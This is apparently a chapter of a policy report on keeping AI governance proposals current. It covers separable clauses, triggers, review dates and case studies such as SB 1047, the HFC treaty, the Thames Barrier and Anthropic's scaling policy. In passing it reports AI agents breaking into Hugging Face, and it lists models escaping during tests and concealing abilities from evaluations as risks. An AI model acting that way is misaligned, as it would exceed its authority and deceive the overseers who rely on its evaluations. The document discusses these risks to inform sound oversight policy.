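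Faster research seems to shorten the useful life of a review. *Systematic online living evidence summaries* cites an estimate that the median useful life is just under three years in fields that publish heavily. One team updating a review of animal models of nerve pain searched again after three years and found 11,000 new publications to screen.

How fast a proposal goes out of date also depends on what counts as out of date. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* examined reviews from 2010 in the Cochrane database, a major collection of medical reviews. Of 204 updated reviews that pooled trial results for a main outcome, only 8 changed their conclusion, though 111 of the 204 updates had added no new trials to that analysis. Many reviews may therefore need new numbers long before a new conclusion. Similarly, a law's threshold could be wrong while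 its basic approach remained sensible.

### The effect of a tenfold speed-up

If research advanced ten times as fast and reviews also went out of date ten times as fast, the median of 5.5 years would fall to under seven months.

| Share of reviews needing an update | Measured time after publication | At ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1 year | 5 weeks |
| 23% | 2 years | 10 weeks |
| 50% | 5.5 years | 6.6 months |

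This is an illustration rather than a forecast. Medical reviews go out of date when new trials finish, and a trial that follows patients for two years takes at least two years, however quickly AI designs it. AI research has fewer delays of this kind, so proposals about AI might age faster than proposals about medicine. The reviews were also unusually good, and the researchers judged the need for updates without experts in each subject. Above all, a proposal can become outdated not only when the evidence changes, as a review can, but also when the law, the government or the companies involved change.

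The think tank example with two likely scenarios shows how much ageing could matter to a preparation budget. Two deep proposals secured 0.45 of the possible value, and twelve memos secured 0.24. If a deep proposal that no longer fits is worth only as much as a memo, and memos do not age, the deep proposals remain the better choice as long as each has at least a 30% chance of still fitting when officials need it. If the risk of going out of date is constant, which roughly matches the medical figures, that chance takes about nine and a half years to fall to 30% at the measured rate. At ten times that rate, it takes about eleven months.

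Detailed proposals probably lose relevance faster than memos because they make more assumptions. If each assumption independently has a 90% chance of holding for a year, a memo with three has a 73% chance of all of them holding, and a full plan with fifteen has a 21% chance. This matters less if most of the fifteen are minor details that somebody could correct in an afternoon.

### Parts that age at different speeds

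Faster research does not make everything else change faster. A clause that names a computing threshold may become outdated at the pace of AI research, but a clause that lets a court review an agency's decision depends on how courts work, which changes slowly. The next American presidential term starts in January 2029 however quickly AI improves. Treaties can last for decades, as the Outer Space Treaty has.

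Suppose a proposal has a technical part with a median life of 5.5 years and a political part with a median life of four years. Suppose also that the whole proposal fails when either part does. If the risks are constant and independent, the proposal has a median life of about 2.3 years, and politics causes 58% of failures. If technology then moves ten times as fast while politics keeps its pace, the median life falls less than fivefold, to just under six months, but technology causes 88% of failures. A drafter who has learned from experience to worry mainly about elections would then be focusing on the less likely cause of failure.

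However, politics may not stay slow, because technology can disrupt it suddenly. In August 2026, about a month after disclosing that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A proposal that assumed OpenAI would resist stronger state rules would have gone out of date in five weeks, even though there had been no election and the law had not changed. Rules about how courts and legislatures work are probably safer to rely on than guesses about what companies or politicians will support.

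### Proposals that gain relevance

Some proposals become more relevant with age because later events bear out their drafters' fears. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes how risks from frontier AI that had been hypothetical became serious, documented concerns in the year after SB 53 passed. It also describes the policymaker's dilemma, in which acting early may entrench ineffective rules and waiting may leave people exposed. A proposal that failed because it was premature can become useful once there is evidence of the risk it addresses.

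This happened to much of SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to have a way to shut a model down promptly before they started training it. From 2026, they would have had to hire an independent auditor every year. The bill defined safety incidents to include a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this clearly raised the risk of mass casualties or similarly grave harm. The Hugging Face break-in might have qualified, though lawyers could have argued about whether it raised that risk enough.

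SB 53, the narrower law that Newsom signed instead, did not cover the break-in. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, calls this a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). One draft of SB 53 would have required independent audits, but only from 2030, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said was to give the auditing industry time to grow.

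Newsom now supports a faster timetable. In November 2026, a little over two years after he vetoed SB 1047, his office recommended mandatory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also lists wider incident reporting and state powers to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap AI that designs its own successors. The shutdown power goes further than SB 1047, which would have required developers to write down the conditions under which they would carry out a shutdown.

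These are recommendations rather than law, and the similarity does not prove that anyone worked from the old text. People are also more likely to remember proposals that were revived than the many that weren't, so one prominent case is weak evidence of how often this happens. Still, the case suggests that an organisation should not discard a proposal just because a governor vetoed it or its numbers are out of date. Someone who revived SB 1047 today could keep its audit and shutdown duties largely as written, but would have to replace the $100 million test.

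## Separating the lasting parts of a proposal from the replaceable ones

The $100 million test in SB 1047 went out of date within months, but most of the duties around it still make sense. Drafters can plan for this by putting the parts that will age fastest where somebody can replace them without reopening the rest. A method from military planning helps drafters first identify those parts.

### Assumption-based planning

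In the late 1980s RAND was helping the US Army plan its doctrine for up to 30 years ahead. The Army had been doing this by extending current trends, which tell planners little about a very uncertain future. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe the alternative that RAND developed, which starts from an existing plan and asks what it takes for granted. It has five steps:

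1. List the plan's assumptions, meaning the claims about the future that it relies on, including those its writers never noticed.
2. Mark the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event could break it while the plan is still in use.
3. Choose signposts, which are observable signs that an assumption is failing.
4. Take shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold.
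5. Take hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. Planners find these by imagining a world in which the assumption has already failed and asking what they would wish they had done.

Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning* illustrates the last two steps with a dinner date and an unreliable car. Taking the car to a garage is a shaping action, and asking a neighbour beforehand to lend theirs is a hedging action. Similarly, if a proposal assumes that a testing agency will have enough staff, its supporters could lobby for the agency's budget as a shaping action and add a clause that lets the agency hire outside testers as a hedging action.

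The most damaging assumptions are often ones that nobody wrote down. In late 2000, Dewar's team told the head of planning at a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to assume an endless economic boom. He was surprised but agreed to consider a downturn, and the market fell before the company had finished doing so. Dewar recommends showing outsiders the list of load-bearing assumptions, with a note that these are all the planners could think of, because a fresh reader will often add an obvious one.

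There is little evidence that the method produces better plans. Dewar and colleagues concede that nobody can prove a planning method's worth without running a rival plan alongside it, so they rely on Army planners' reports that it was useful. But the method takes so few resources that preventing an occasional mistake would make it worthwhile.

It also works better on mature plans, because people drafting a tentative plan have not yet had to make the trade-offs that reveal their assumptions. A one-page idea for a licensing law doesn't name the agency that would issue the licences, so nobody can ask whether that agency will survive the next election. A think tank with fifty memos will therefore learn little about how they might fail until it drafts the main clauses of at least a few.

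### Agreements off the shelf

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, recommend a similar separation for treaties. Writing for Chatham House, a London policy institute, they doubt that the United States and China will accept binding limits on AI until a crisis makes refusal too costly. They want states to draft "off-the-shelf" agreements now and adopt them if the crisis comes. Such an agreement has to meet three conditions:

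- It has a fixed core. In the first draft, states settle what the agreement covers, its main obligations and wording, and in general terms how to deal with countries that break it.
- States can tailor the other parts. Negotiators choose from a menu of sectors, institutions and measures to suit the crisis, and they can amend the agreement later.
- Existing bodies can help enforce it. For example, the Financial Stability Board already has arrangements for coordinating in a crisis, which governments could extend to financial shocks caused by AI.

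The fixed core is hard to reconcile with the paper's premise that states refuse limits today. Those states have little reason to settle the main obligations of a treaty that would impose limits, although a dormant draft commits them to less than a treaty in force. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest leaving the hardest questions, including enforcement and who bears the costs, until states approve the agreement and bring it into force. That would make the draft easier to finish, but it could delay the slowest part of the negotiation until the crisis.

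### The treaty on HFC gases

Their main example is an agreement on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which manufacturers adopted for refrigerators and air conditioners in place of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. HFCs do not harm ozone but are strong greenhouse gases. Over a century, a tonne of HFC-134a warms the planet as much as 1,430 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

In 2009 Micronesia and Mauritius proposed adding HFCs to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that controls ozone-damaging chemicals. Canada, Mexico and the United States submitted a complete draft that September. The draft appears in *Draft decisions and proposed amendments to the Montreal Protocol* (2009), published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). In October 2016 the treaty's members adopted the Kigali Amendment. Wilkinson and colleagues write that the ready draft led to a faster agreement, but they cite only a general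 UN page about the Protocol. Comparing the draft with the final text, UNEP's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, is a better test of that claim.

| Part | North American draft, 2009 | Kigali Amendment, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | A new article and annex in the Montreal Protocol | The same |
| Method | Gradual cuts in production and use, from a baseline to a low plateau | The same |
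| Gases | 21 | 18 of those 21, with identical warming values |
| Ratifications needed | 20, or 70 for the ban on trade with non-members | The same |
| Country groups | Two (developed and developing) | Four (two of each) |
| Baseline years | 2004–2006 | 2011–2013 for developed countries; 2020–2022 or 2024–2026 for developing ones |
| First limit for developed countries | 2013 | 2019 or 2020 |
| First limit for developing countries | 2016 | 2024 or 2028 |
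| Final level for developed countries | 15% of baseline from 2033 | 15% from 2036 |
| Final level for developing countries | 15% of baseline from 2043 | 20% from 2045, or 15% from 2047 |

The drafters had largely foreseen which parts would change. They put most of the dates, percentages and baseline years in square brackets, which mark unsettled wording in a draft treaty. But they did not bracket the extra time developing countries would get, which became one of the hardest questions.

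They also had to keep moving the starting date. The *North American amendment proposal to phase down use of HFCs* (2011) had the first limit for developed countries start in 2015. The next version moved the start to 2016, according to Hydrocarbons21's *Montreal Protocol*, and by July 2016 it was 2019, according to EPA's *Benefits of Addressing HFCs under the Montreal Protocol* (2016). In each version, the first limit was three or four years away. A clause starting the limit four years after adoption would have produced nearly the same dates without any redrafting, and drafters of AI proposals could include a similar clause with little extra work.

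The early draft does not seem to have saved much time. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 October 2016* (2016) recounts that the members spent several years disputing whether to form a group to discuss an amendment. Countries led by India, China and Brazil argued that HFCs belonged under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. The members did not agree to work towards an amendment to the Montreal Protocol until November 2015. The choice of treaty therefore took six years to win acceptance, although it was the same in the first draft and the last.

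The members settled many of the replaceable parts in the final week. UNEP's *Party proposals regarding baselines, freeze dates and first reduction steps* records that India had wanted developing countries' use of the gases to keep growing until 2031, while the African countries and the European Union had wanted a freeze in 2021. Negotiators also cut the number of proposed groups of developing countries from six to two.

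The draft may have saved a few days at that point. Lawyers were writing the final text while negotiators were still deciding what it should contain, and a ready structure must have helped. But the lawyers needed new wording for the four country groups, because the Protocol had never had such groups. Much of the rest followed the pattern of earlier amendments, which the lawyers could have copied in 2016 without the draft.

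Early texts were also useful for meeting deadlines and comparing options. The treaty's members could consider an amendment in 2009 only if somebody submitted one by 4 May. Micronesia and Mauritius met that deadline. The North American countries missed it and presented their proposal as a supplement. By 2016 there were four rival proposals for an expert panel to compare. The panel estimated that the North American schedule would prevent almost three times as much warming gas in developing countries by 2050 as India's would, at little more than a third of the cost to the fund that helps those countries comply.

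The existing treaty probably saved far more time than the draft did. It already had nearly every country as a member, that fund, a reporting system and a record of success. By July 2026, 173 of its 198 members had ratified the amendment, and world production and use of HFCs had peaked in 2023, according to UNEP's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). Frontier AI has no comparable treaty to amend. The case therefore supports relying on existing bodies, but is less encouraging for someone drafting a new treaty on AI training. It is also weak evidence about crises, since no sudden disaster forced the agreement.

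### Who may change a definition

The Montreal Protocol makes some of its parts easier to change than others. Adding a new class of gases requires an amendment, which countries must ratify, but tightening the schedule for a gas already on the list requires only an adjustment, which takes effect automatically. National legislators can similarly fix a definition in a statute, so that only another law can change it, or let a regulator update it. Winter and Bullock favour the second option for terms such as "frontier model", because regulators can usually act faster than legislatures.

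Letting regulators update parts of a law reduces democratic control, because unelected officials then decide which companies the law covers. A government could also use this power to exempt its friends. Winter and Bullock would limit how much regulators may change and keep them answerable to Congress and the White House.

In the United States, the regulator may also lose in court. In its 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. The ruling recognised that Congress may still expressly authorise an agency to define a term, so Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026) goes too far when it concludes that Congress can no longer leave such definitions to agencies. A vague grant of power is still risky. Courts also require clear authorisation from Congress when an agency claims authority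 over a matter of great economic or political significance, and LawAI warns that defining frontier AI could count as one. Drafters who want an updatable definition should therefore state plainly that the agency may change it, and how far.

Companies lose some certainty as well, because a model that is exempt when they start training it may be covered when they finish. LawAI's *Scoping and Definitions Comments* (2025), written for a Californian working group, suggests predictable review dates, set procedures, enough money and expertise for the regulator, and limits on what the regulator may change. Such limits help with all three problems, but they can stop the regulator from keeping up with the technology. If a law allowed thresholds only between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ operations, the regulator could not cover a dangerous model trained with 10²⁴.

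Some definitions stay current without being revised. The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, points out that the EU's AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models rather than by a fixed figure. This is useful because regulators do not always use their powers to update definitions. But the comparison does not measure danger. A model that can help design a pathogen may no longer count as advanced once a better model appears, even though it is no safer.

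### Naming a harm or a technology

Drafters also choose whether to name a technology or the function or harm that worries them. The American home-taping law of 1992 named a type of recorder and did not cover the personal computer. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by its result. According to the National Law Review, a single incident must kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. Those thresholds will still make sense if developers replace today's models with something quite different.

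A rule that names a technology uses it as a substitute for the harm, as compute thresholds do. Researchers at LawAI call it "governance misspecification" when the substitute drifts away from the rule's purpose. Naming the harm avoids the drift but has the same three costs as letting a regulator update a definition:

- Companies have less certainty. A developer can calculate a model's training compute before it starts, but it may need months of tests to learn whether the model could contribute to 50 deaths, and experts may still disagree about the results.
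- Lawsuits are more likely, because a company that the government fines can argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.
- Legislators have less control, because a regulator or judge decides how likely a harm must be before the rule applies.

The HFC agreement combines the two approaches. It lists particular gases, so companies know what it covers, but it also gives each gas a warming value and limits the total. Each country can choose which gases to cut, as long as the overall harm falls. AI policy has no agreed measure of danger that could be used in the same way.

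Another option is to regulate the developer instead of the model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, observes that powerful AI systems increasingly combine several models with other software, so the features of any one model don't reliably show what the system can do. A law aimed at companies avoids this problem but could fail to cover a system a government builds for itself.

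### A reporting duty in two versions

Suppose a country's law requires any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the national AI testing centre whether the model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon or attack power and water supplies. The company must report within 30 days of the end of training and before release.

| Assumption | Load-bearing? | What could break it |
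|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models need more than 10²⁶ operations of training | Yes | Better training methods, or more computing power while the model is running |
| Private companies build them | Yes | A government project |
| The danger begins at release | Yes | Theft, escape during a test, or use inside the company |
| Training has a clear end, and 30 days is soon enough | Yes | Systems that keep learning, or that help build a successor within weeks |
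| Developers can tell what their models can do | Yes | Abilities that the tests miss or the model conceals |
| The law names the dangers that matter most | Yes | A new threat, such as help in seizing power |
| Dangerous developers are within the country's jurisdiction | Yes | Foreign models that anyone can download |
| The testing centre will continue to exist | No, if another agency can take over | Abolition or a merger |

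Even this short duty depends on seven assumptions, any of which could fail. Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws in several countries rely on the assumption about training compute even though developers have found other ways to improve their systems, such as having models reason for longer before they answer.

The drafters could split the duty in two, putting what should last in the statute and the rest in a schedule that the regulator can update.

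| Question | Statute | First version of the schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Who must test for dangerous capabilities? | Developers that meet a measure in the schedule | Those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Who must report them? | Any developer that knows of one, or should know, including public agencies and their contractors | No further limits |
| What counts as dangerous? | The ability to contribute seriously to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in one incident | Biological weapons and attacks on power and water, with approved tests for each |
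| When must they report? | Promptly after discovery, and always before release or extensive internal use | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in immediate danger |
| Who receives the report? | A government agency and a legislative committee with security clearance | The national AI testing centre, through a secure channel |

California law already includes parts of this. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the deadlines match SB 53's rules for reporting serious incidents. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

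Separating the duty to test from the duty to report spares small companies much of the cost. A start-up below the threshold would not have to run expensive tests, but it would have to report any danger it found. Because it might then avoid looking for dangers, the statute also covers those it should have known about. The statute still specifies who must do what, so it does not seem robust merely because it is vague.

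| Future | Original duty | Rewritten duty |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap training | Misses dangerous models below the threshold | Requires reports of known dangers at once, and tests after the regulator lowers the threshold |
| AI built by a state | Does not cover a government project | Covers the country's own agencies and contractors, but not foreign states |
| Open models at the frontier | Gives warning of large domestic models, but does not cover people who modify them with little computing power | Also covers people who modify a model and learn that it is dangerous, but not developers abroad |
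| AI research done mainly by AI | May bring a report after the system has helped to build its successor | Requires a report before extensive internal use, if the developer recognises the danger |

The rewritten duty does better in all four futures but doesn't solve the problem in any of them. If training becomes cheap enough for thousands of groups to build dangerous models, the agency could not check whether they all reported, or act on every report it received. The rewritten duty therefore still depends on there being few groups building dangerous models. Once that is no longer true, the country needs a different policy, such as stronger defences against pathogens and cyberattacks.

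If a state builds the AI, politics will be a larger obstacle to the reporting duty than wording. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee reports that legislators added an exemption for lawful federal government activity to SB 53 during drafting. A national government would probably want a similar exemption for its own project. Even without one, officials running the project would report to other officials of the same government, so the rewritten duty also sends the reports to legislators.

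For open models, either version gives the government at most a warning. If AI does most AI research, a regulator that takes six months to update its schedule may always be behind, and some changes would have to happen automatically.

Dewar warns that making a plan can introduce new assumptions. The rewritten proposal assumes that the regulator will be competent and willing to act, and that no court will rule against its power. As shaping actions, the drafters could secure the regulator's budget and state plainly that it may update the schedule. As a hedge, they could provide that the first version of the schedule stays in force if the regulator never updates it or a court removes its power to do so. The country would then still have the original duty to test the largest models, as well as the wider duty to report known dangers.

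## Triggers, review dates and expiry

The rewritten reporting duty lets a regulator change the computing threshold but does not specify when. Similarly, contingent proposals often omit the conditions under which they apply, and officials will then argue about those conditions during the crisis. Drafters can set the conditions in advance with a trigger, which is the value of a signpost at which a prepared action starts or somebody has to make a decision.

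Suppose a government has a plan to station inspectors at the data centres of the largest AI developers. A usable trigger for the plan would answer five questions:

| Question | Answer (invented) |
|---|---|
| What do officials measure? | The longest software project that the best AI model can finish alone, in hours of a skilled person's work |
| Who measures it? | The national AI testing centre, which has access to unreleased models |
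| At what value does the trigger go off? | 40 hours, or one working week |
| How much warning does this leave? | The time until models can finish 16-week projects, when the drafters expect AI to develop its successors with little supervision |
| What happens next? | The minister has to decide whether to send the inspectors |

### Whether the warning comes early enough

A warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to measure, decide and act. Suppose the length of the projects AI can finish doubles every six months. Going from one week to 16 weeks then takes four doublings, or 24 months. The testing centre needs three months to test the models and report, the government needs three to decide, and hiring inspectors and arranging access takes nine. That totals 15 months, so the inspectors would be in place nine months before AI can finish 16-week projects.

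If AI progresses ten times as fast, the four doublings take 2.4 months. The institutions still need 15 months, so the inspectors arrive more than a year late.

| Invented figures | Normal pace | Tenfold pace | Tenfold pace, slow work done in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from trigger to danger | 24 months | 2.4 months | 10 weeks |
| Measuring and reporting | 3 months | 3 months | 4 weeks |
| Deciding | 3 months | 3 months | 1 week |
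| Acting | 9 months | 9 months | 4 weeks |
| Result | 9 months early | 12.6 months late | About 1 week early |

Lowering the trigger would not solve the problem. If progress ran at the tenfold pace throughout, there would be 25 doublings in 15 months. The trigger would then have to be a task that takes a person less than a tenth of a second. AI has long been able to do such tasks, so the government would in effect have to start immediately.

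The last column shows what the government can do instead. The legislature authorises inspections in advance, the government hires and trains the inspectors before it needs them, and the testing centre tests new models continuously. Even then, one slow report would use up the spare week. The government also pays for inspectors who may never have anything to inspect. A think tank that holds money in reserve until it sees which scenario is coming must meet the same timing condition.

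### Actions with limits and a map of routes

Governments often face a series of such decisions. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out a method for planning the whole series. Planners commit to some actions now and prepare a framework for choosing later ones. Every action has a limit, a condition beyond which it no longer achieves its aim. For example, a sea wall might work until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres. Planners work out which actions could replace each one when it reaches its limit.

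Planners draw the possible sequences of actions like an underground railway map. Each line is an action and ends where that action stops working, and the stations mark where planners can switch to another line. The map stays the same if the sea rises faster than expected, but planners reach the end of the line sooner.

*Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea-level rise* (Stephens, Bell and Lawrence, 2018) separates the early warning, called a signal, from the trigger at which planners start to change course. Both have to come before the threshold at which harm begins. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI with a similar division between "yellow lines" and "red lines". A developer whose model approaches a yellow line adds protection and oversight.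 Crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or release.

A simple map for AI oversight might look like this:

| Action | Works until | Possible next actions |
|---|---|---|
| Developers voluntarily share models before release | A leading developer refuses | Mandatory reporting, licensing |
| Mandatory reporting | Officials learn of dangers they have no power to stop | Licensing, a power to suspend services |
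| Licensing | Dangerous models come from countries outside the scheme | A treaty with inspections, stronger defences |
| Treaty with inspections | Training becomes too cheap for inspectors to find | Stronger defences |

Drawing the map helps planners notice slow steps that must start early. Diplomats, for example, would have to start negotiating a treaty while licensing still works. The map can also show that an early action rules out a later one. If a government won voluntary cooperation by promising never to require licences, it would lose one of its two next steps.

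The method needs somebody to watch for the limits. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, point out that researchers had worked on choosing signposts but had not settled how to design a monitoring system around them. AI policy planners also have to guess the limits, such as when a licensing scheme will stop working, whereas engineers can calculate when water will come over a wall.

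### The Thames Estuary plan

The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, has used adaptive pathways to protect London since 2012. Its *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) describes defences that protect 1.42 million people. These defences include 330 kilometres of walls and embankments, and the Thames Barrier, a row of gates across the river that staff close when they expect a very high tide.

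The planners set how high each wall must be at each stage but left the dates open. If the sea rises faster than they projected, they bring the dates forward. Staff track ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the defences and the number of people at risk. They check the indicators every five years and revise the whole plan every ten.

One indicator, how often the barrier closes, has a clear limit. The barrier needs regular maintenance, so staff should close it no more than 50 times a year on average. By early 2021 they had closed it nearly 200 times in almost 40 years, or about five times a year. Raising the walls upstream would reduce closures, because staff could let higher tides through. But building walls takes years, and waiting for the fiftieth closure would be too late, so planners decide when to act based on when they project closures will reach the limit.

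That projection changed a lot. Brand and Haigh, in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, describe a model that simulates closures under many combinations of sea level, tides, storms and river flow. Its results helped to bring the deadline for raising the upstream walls forward from 2065 to 2050, partly because of newer climate data and partly because the model included tidal cycles that peak every few years and make closures more frequent. The limit of 50 stayed the same, but planners now expected to reach it sooner.

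According to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the ten-year review made other changes too:

- The deadline for deciding what to do about the barrier moved from 2050 to 2040.
- The original plan had favoured two options, upgrading the barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. The costs and benefits of the options now looked much closer, so the agency kept all of them open.
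- The time allowed for planning the downstream upgrades rose from 5 years to between 10 and 15.

The Environment Agency has seven options for the Thames Barrier, including a new barrier further downstream and areas of marsh that would store flood water. Whichever option it picks, it expects to need a barrier with locks and a second set of gates by 2120. Keeping all seven options open is expensive. According to the agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, it needs rights to the land for every option until it chooses one, and demand for land in the area is very high.

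The new dates may already be too late. Greenwich Wire (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in August that officials had told ministers the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because staff are closing the gates more often than expected. The plan allows 30 years from choosing an option in 2040 to having it in operation by 2070. With the same lead time, a replacement needed between 2050 and 2060 would have to be chosen between 2020 and 2030.

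The agency can perhaps save some of those 30 years, but its comfortable margin disappeared within about three years of the review. The Thames is also an easy case, since the sea there rises by a few millimetres a year and nobody gains by hiding the tide readings.

### The Sahm rule in 2024

A trigger can also go off when the event it is meant to detect is not happening. In 2019 Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the US Federal Reserve, proposed that the government automatically send money to households at the start of a recession. Payments would begin when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rose at least half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous 12 months. In the data since 1970, this had happened early in every American recession and at no other time.

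In July 2024 unemployment reached 4.3%, triggering the Sahm rule, but no recession followed. Output grew at an annual rate of about 3% that quarter, and by October the measure had fallen back below the half-point threshold. Sahm had warned that the rule might mislead people this time. Immigration and people returning to work had increased the number of job seekers, so unemployment rose without a wave of layoffs. The rule depends on the assumption that rising unemployment means employers are cutting back.

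Congress had never adopted the payments. If it had, the first year's payments would have totaled 0.7% of GDP, about $200 billion, or $600 per resident. Inflation was still above the Federal Reserve's 2% target, so the extra spending would probably have pushed prices up a little. The Federal Reserve might also have delayed its September interest rate cut. This would have been a costly mistake but not a disaster. A false alarm that shut down AI services in hospitals could do much more harm.

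Drafters can limit this harm by having the trigger require a decision instead of starting an action automatically. Officials deciding in August 2024 would have seen that the economy was still growing. In a real recession, though, Congress might have spent months arguing. Automatic action therefore suits measures that are cheap or easy to reverse, such as extra testing of a model. For a measure like a shutdown, drafters can require a named official to decide within a few days and specify what happens if the official does nothing.

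Sahm could test her half-point threshold against 50 years of monthly figures, and it still gave a false alarm. AI triggers have no such record to be tested against. Anthropic's economic framework, which sorts policies by the unemployment rate, could make the opposite error and miss real job losses. The official rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, so it could stay low even if AI had permanently displaced many of them.

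### If-then commitments at Anthropic

In 2024 Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, argued for what he called if-then commitments, which require a developer to have certain safeguards in place if its AI model has a certain dangerous capability. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to make sure that users could not easily get this help. People can agree on such a commitment even if they disagree about when a model will have the capability.

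Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy on this idea in September 2023. The policy defined the first levels of capability and safeguards in detail, and left the later ones largely undefined until the company knew more. In May 2025 Anthropic activated the stricter safeguards for the first time, mainly against chemical and biological weapons.

In February 2026 the company restructured the policy. Anthropic (2026) explains that the thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies took so long that they finished after more powerful models were available. The company applied the safeguards as a precaution,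 which is a sensible default when a test is inconclusive.

The "then" was also a problem. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but its own uncertainty weakened its case, and governments had turned their attention to competitiveness and growth. One company may be unable to provide some safeguards for later levels. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that protecting model weights from the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

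Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. It adds nonbinding public goals and a report every three to six months on the risks from Anthropic's models, which outsiders review in some circumstances. Anthropic has therefore replaced part of its trigger system with regular reviews.

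The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic no longer promises to hold back a potentially unsafe model if a competitor has already released one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, judges that honesty about constraints is better than commitments the company would not keep. But it also raises the concern that other companies, eleven of which had adopted similar frameworks, will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Both reactions are reasonable, and they point to the same weakness: a company that writes its own trigger can rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient. A legislature can also rewrite its triggers, but it has to do so in public and by a vote.

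The change log of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and 8 July, an average of one every five weeks since February. The first major revision came after 13 months. A proposal that relies on the details of a company's policy would need checking about every five weeks.

### Triggers for AI incidents

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) designed eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident should trigger an international response, then applied them to ten incidents. Under the criteria, five incidents called for escalation, two for a lower-level alert, and three for neither. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI had a clear role, such as a state-backed hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude.

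Triggers worked less well for harms that build up gradually. At the peak, users of the Grok chatbot were making about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. Each image alone might count as moderate harm, so a trigger applied to each incident separately would miss the problem. European rules for financial firms avoid this by requiring them to group computer failures that have the same cause.

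Some harms have no clear start. OpenAI found that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A trigger based on the presence of harm would always be on, and officials would learn to ignore it. Gomez and colleagues suggest triggers based on unusual changes, just as banks expect some fraud and react when losses exceed a set level.

Legal requirements often take effect only after harm occurs, even when they could be triggered by danger. Gomez and colleagues point out that under California's SB 53, stolen model weights count as a critical incident only if the theft leads to death, injury or property damage. By contrast, countries must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues would apply the same approach to stolen weights, loss of control over a model and help with weapons of mass destruction.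 They think such early triggers make sense when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and the resulting damage.

They conclude that a trigger depends on definitions, which are useless without data. AI developers hold most of the data on early signs of danger and have the least incentive to report it. Ten incidents are a small sample, and other assessors might have judged some of them differently, but anyone can find the gaps in the laws by reading the texts.

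### Half of AI research

Sarma and colleagues suggest a policy trigger for an intelligence explosion itself. If AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research, planners should revise any assumption that powerful AI is still far off. The threshold is precise, but there are several ways to measure how much of the research is automated.

Suppose a research project used to take 100 hours of human work: 40 writing code, 40 running experiments and 20 deciding what to try. AI now does all the coding and half the work on experiments, and people spend 15 hours checking the results. A company could truthfully report that AI does 60% of the original work, saves people 45% of their time, writes all of the code, or makes none of the decisions about what to try. Only some of these figures would set off the trigger.

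METR's assessment of Anthropic offers another measure, the share of progress that comes from AI. On METR's central estimates, AI contributes 0.8 of every 2 units of progress, or 40%. Across the range of speeds that would not surprise METR, AI's share is between 18% and 53%, so this evidence can't establish whether AI accounts for half of Anthropic's progress.

The text therefore has to state what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. METR's range would set off a trigger that applies unless the assessor can rule out a share above 50%, but not one that requires the assessor to show that the share is above 50%. This choice matters more here than whether the threshold is 40% or 50%.

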